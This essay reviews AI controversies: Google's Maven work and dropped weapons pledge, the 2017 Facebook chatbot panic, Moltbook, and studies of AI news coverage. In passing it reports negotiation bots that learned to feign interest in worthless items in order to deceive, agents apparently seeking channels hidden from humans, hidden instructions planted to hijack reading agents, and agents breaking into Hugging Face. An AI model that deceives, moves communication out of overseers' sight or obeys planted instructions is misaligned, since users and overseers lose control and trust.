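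People still approve the targets, so autonomous weapons were further off than the academics suggested. But the academics were right that the work was heading that way. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An officer who has only a few seconds for each target still makes a decision, but exercises little judgment. A general who had expanded Maven's use in support of Ukraine agreed that it was a weapons system and expected all such work to become automated eventually.

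The evidence about civilian deaths is weaker. An American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and a member of the Maven team later claimed that the victims would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project. Maven played no part in that strike, and nobody can know whether using it would have prevented the strike. Greater accuracy would not necessarily reduce total deaths. If software halves the proportion of strikes that kill civilians but commanders order three times as many strikes, more civilians die. Manson's book, as Kraus describes it, does not settle which effect is larger.

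### What became of the pledge

Google's promise about weapons lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 the company removed the whole passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue", according to *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025). In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, according to *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (The Star, 2025).

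Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. They argued that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together, partly to support national security (Fortune, 2025). This is a reason to work with the American military, which Google had already said in 2018 it would do, but it does not explain why Google had to drop its ban on weapons.

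The next big contract came in April 2026. On 27 April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse to let the Pentagon use Gemini, Google's main AI model, for classified work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) says that they included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Their main argument, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, was that Google cannot see how its models are used on a classified network cut off from the internet, so it would have to take the Pentagon's word for it. The next day The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had signed the agreement. It allows use for "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

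*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google's agreement with the Pentagon says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts said that nothing in the agreement obliges the Pentagon to comply. According to Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, Google must also remove technical safeguards that interfere with lawful uses. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone, but worried about the precedent because such terms would be difficult to tighten once the models were capable enough.

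The protest letter gathered about 1,000 signatures, a fifth of the highest count in 2018, and Google did not give way. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, blamed layoffs, which have made technology workers easier to replace. She also said that after 2018 Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organise. Some employees had not heard of the deal. Google's competitors had accepted similar terms, except for Anthropic, which refused. The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordering the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the order in court.

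## Was Oscar Schwartz right that the press got AI wrong?

On 25 July 2018, the Guardian published *'The discourse is unhinged'* (2018), an attack on how journalists write about AI by Oscar Schwartz, a writer who studies how digital technology influences culture. Its subheading blames self-proclaimed "AI influencers" on social media who paraphrase Elon Musk and cash in on the hype. According to getAbstract's summary, *The Discourse Is Unhinged*, Schwartz thought the media preferred end-of-the-world scenarios to the small advances researchers were making, and that this might hurt the research.

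Schwartz relied heavily on Zachary Lipton, who taught machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. In an extract from Schwartz's article that appears in *The unhinged discourse around AI*, a blog post by the Observer columnist John Naughton, Lipton accuses journalists of misrepresenting research to collect clicks and retweets. Schwartz added that more and more researchers feared false expectations would harm the field's progress and the responsible use of its inventions.

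### Lipton's epidemic

Lipton had been complaining about AI coverage since 2017, when he was still a doctoral student in San Diego. His post *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, on the blog Approximately Correct, attributes bad coverage to high demand for stories about AI and a shortage of people able to write them well. Few researchers could write for ordinary readers and few journalists could follow the research, so charlatans met the demand. Lipton knew the temptation to cater to that demand from blogging for a data science site, where his articles on deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most recent advances, drew about ten times as many readers as his others.

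Schwartz thought the consequences were serious because voters and politicians can't sensibly regulate something they don't understand. In replies to readers, he compared this to the press's failure to explain derivatives before the financial crash. He also thought people were worrying about sentient machines while overlooking discrimination by algorithms, lost jobs and news feeds designed only to attract clicks.

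Lipton didn't count good and bad articles, so "epidemic" was his impression. One reader told him he was exaggerating, because mainstream journalists usually did distinguish programs built for one task from AGI. Lipton replied that misinformation far outweighed good coverage, though he named a few exceptions, including Cade Metz, who later wrote the New York Times story on malicious use. InfoQ's *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* partly excused journalists because machine learning rests on statistics that are hard to explain to a general reader in a short article.

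### The bots that Facebook didn't shut down

Schwartz's main example was a story from the summer of 2017 about two Facebook chatbots. The experiment behind it used a bargaining game in which two players see the same books, hats and balls and have to agree, by typing messages, on who gets what. Each player has a private list of what the items are worth, and both score nothing if they fail to agree. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 of these conversations between people hired online and trained a program to imitate them. The program wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

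The researchers therefore had the program practise against another copy of itself. After each conversation, the training software reinforced the word choices that had led to a high score. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said there was "no reward to sticking to English language", in a remark that Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* took from Fast Company. When both copies learned at once, each could adapt to the other's odd phrasing, and their messages drifted away from English. One copy wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me".

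Lewis and colleagues dealt with this by letting only one copy learn, while its partner stayed fixed as an imitation human, and by regularly retraining the learner on the human conversations. They described both methods in the paper they published in June 2017, six weeks before the first reports of an emergency.

Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook "shutting" its AI after bots invent own*, an article by the Indian fact-checkers BOOM, traces what happened next. On 14 July Fast Company's design site asked whether people should stop AI from inventing languages. It said that the researchers had noticed the bots chattering in a new language and then "stopped it". They had stopped the drift into a new language, but the phrase was easy to misread as saying they had stopped the bots. The Mary Sue's *Artificial Intelligence Invents New Language Humans Can't Understand* said, apparently as a joke,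 that Facebook had shut down "the robot revolution".

Later in July, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, argued in public about whether AI threatened civilisation. This gave journalists a new reason to write about the experiment. An Indian news agency wrongly reported that the experiment took place a few days after the argument. The story spread around the world between 30 July and 1 August. The Independent reported that Facebook had shut its robots down, and the Sun asked whether machines were taking over.

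Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" on 31 July and pointed out that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as unplugging AI. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* corrected the story the next day, with Lipton explaining that the bots were no more sentient than "a bowl of noodles".

The correction had flaws too. The Register blamed a software bug, whereas the paper describes the drift as a result of training both bots at once. The Register also doubted that the bots were using anything like a language. Kahn (2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*) says that the repetitions carried meaning, and that "i i can i i i everything else" meant that the speaker would take three items and leave the rest. Mark Wilson, who wrote the Fast Company article, told BOOM that the researchers had probably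 paused the program briefly to change it. The headlines misled readers mainly by implying that Facebook had been frightened.

A worried journalist could have found better material elsewhere in the paper for an article that was both alarming and accurate. The bots sometimes pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could give it up later as a concession, though nobody had programmed them to do this. A machine that learns to deceive because deception works is a real problem for anyone who wants to control it. The researchers also told the people who tested the bots that they were talking to other humans, and few seemed to realize they weren't.

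Batra felt he was watching "that same movie" again in early 2026, when AI agents began posting on Moltbook, a discussion site where only bots may post. Some agents seemed to ask for encrypted channels that humans could not read. One science site reported a threat of a "total purge" of humanity, and Musk saw the early stages of the singularity, the supposed moment when machines begin to escape human control.

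Kahn explains that the Facebook bots drifted from English because they were learning by trial and error and the shorthand worked, whereas the Moltbook agents ran on language models that were no longer learning. Those models had been trained on a great deal of science fiction and human chat, in which characters often ask to talk privately, and probably also on news stories about the Facebook bots. Of the three most widely shared screenshots, two were linked to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that did not exist.

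But Moltbook was dangerous in a more ordinary way. Its agents could use software on their owners' computers, and 2.6% of the posts in one analysis contained hidden instructions meant to hijack any agent that read them. A security company found 1.5 million access keys in an unprotected database. Kahn also points out that a bot merely imitating a plotter can still do damage if it has the tools. Future agents that learn continually from experience might well develop private codes that people struggle to monitor. The 2017 headlines therefore described something that could eventually matter, though it had not happened at Facebook.

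### What British newspapers mostly printed

Critics naturally choose the worst examples, so neither story shows how typical such coverage was. The best evidence for Britain in 2018 comes from Brennen and Nielsen of Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, who analysed 760 articles about AI that six outlets, including the Guardian, published between January and August. Their report, released that December, cites Schwartz's essay but describes a rather different problem.

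Most of the coverage was routine. Nearly 60% of the news articles were tied to industry news, such as a product launch or a company's announcement, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. About 33% of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, which was nearly twice the share from universities and six times the share from government. The Guardian was the only one of the six outlets to cite academics more than any other group, at 32.7% of its sources.

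Musk appeared in 88 of the articles, or 12%. That is a lot for one businessman and seems to support Schwartz's joke about influencers who paraphrase Musk, though more than half of the 88 were in MailOnline. The other five outlets published at most 43 of them over eight months, or about one a month each.

These figures make it hard to believe that doomsday stories dominated the British press. Brennen and Nielsen thought journalists were too close to the industry, repeated its claims about what AI could do, and rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to a problem. They also thought treating AI as a private business matter left little room for public action. Brennen, the lead author, said one likely cause was that newspapers had been cutting their specialist science and technology reporters.

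The study does not refute Schwartz, though. It counts articles rather than readers, and if Lipton's tenfold difference is typical, one sensational story can reach more people than several dull ones. It also leaves out social media, where Schwartz's influencers worked. Lipton blamed big companies as well as journalists, telling The Register that the companies' laboratories promoted their results too aggressively and published articles that looked like journalism but made little effort to be objective. He and the Oxford researchers therefore agreed that readers were getting an inflated picture of AI and that companies were partly responsible. Schwartz's essay, as others summarise it, puts more weight on fear of AI.

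Later research mostly supports the Oxford version. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Nielsen quotes Lipton's complaint to the Guardian and compares it with a review of 30 published studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and treated AI as an economic subject. Researchers in Canada also found that critics of AI rarely appeared in the traditional media. But *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), an analysis of three of the best-known American newspapers, found that their tone was generally cautious and that they focused more on everyday uses than on speculation. Articles were more positive when the only sources discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers.

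*What to expect when you're expecting robots*, a later paper by the Oxford team drawing on the same material, describes how journalists build up expectations through the sources they choose and the comparisons they make. One article might credit AI with detecting cancer, another with saving energy and a third with delivering coffee. These were separate programs, and none could do what the others did. But because journalists called them all AI, readers could easily imagine a single technology that solves nearly any problem, which the researchers call a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence". Naughton's advice that journalists write "machine learning" when that is what they mean would have helped a little.

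That impression was wrong in 2018. It is much less wrong in 2026, when a single model can write software, translate, and discuss a medical scan. Schwartz and Lipton feared that inflated expectations might stop the field from advancing, which did not happen. They also worried that a misinformed public would make bad decisions about AI, which is much harder to test.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

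Lipton's point about sentient machines and overlooked discrimination is an early form of the distraction argument, the claim that talk of distant AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Brennen and Nielsen found this argument in a handful of Guardian articles from 2018. It became far more prominent after ChatGPT's release. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 leading article in which the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

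According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the argument holds only if talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as more hype and investment or more prominence for technology executives, and those effects draw effort away from present harms. Both links are doubtful. Investment may have risen because ChatGPT impressed people, and the fears may have followed from the investment. The link is stronger for executives, since those who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could well delay action on present harms, but they could do that without mentioning extinction.

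Part of the argument is about readers and can be tested. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Everyone then rated various risks.

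The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe.

One result in the second experiment went the other way. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. On some other measures, concern about present harms rose slightly. Overall, the experiments are fairly good evidence against the idea that readers who worry about extinction stop worrying about bias.

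The study tests only part of the distraction argument. Participants rated risks straight after reading five headlines and didn't have to choose between them, whereas an editor with one front page or a minister with a limited budget does. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, goes too far when it concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

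### The opposite complaint

By 2025 some journalists were making almost the opposite charge to Schwartz's, that their colleagues were so afraid of falling for hype that they failed to tell readers how fast AI was improving. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, accused mainstream outlets of "lamentably failing to grapple" with its importance. *The Case for Journalism on AI* complained that many of them dismissed talk of AGI as marketing. A contributor to Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, compared this to the decades in which journalists treated climate change with too little urgency. The Columbia Journalism Review described similar appeals from Casey Newton, a technology journalist, and Joshua Rothman of the *New Yorker*. It also interviewed the critic Max Read, who wanted journalists to define AGI precisely before announcing its arrival.

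Some critics still share Schwartz's view. In September 2026, after several weeks of alarming news, Bode (2026) accused the American press of telling people that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*. Jeff Jarvis, in an essay summarised in *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story* (Downes, 2026), wanted reporters to investigate the beliefs and power of the people who run AI companies instead of treating them as sages. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) repeated the argument that apocalyptic fears distract from AI's real problems, and added that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

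This is partly right, and it fits what Brennen and Nielsen found about sources in 2018. Companies have an interest in making their products seem powerful, and frightening products seem powerful. But a claim can serve a company's interests and still be true. Ball also states that most of the industry's predictions have been wrong, which is too sweeping. The February 2018 report on malicious use, which had authors at OpenAI, made some good forecasts. The danger also doesn't depend on whether AI is aware of anything, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 are an example.

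The complaint that scepticism left readers unprepared is therefore stronger in late 2026 than it was when people first made it. A reader who had learned from the Facebook affair that frightening stories about AI are always nonsense would have been poorly prepared to understand that break-in. But believing the companies more readily can't be the remedy, because journalists already believe them too readily. Felix Simon, who researches AI and the news, makes this point in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*. In 2017, journalists could have got the story right by reading the paper. That is harder when a company announces what an unreleased model can do and outsiders can't test it.
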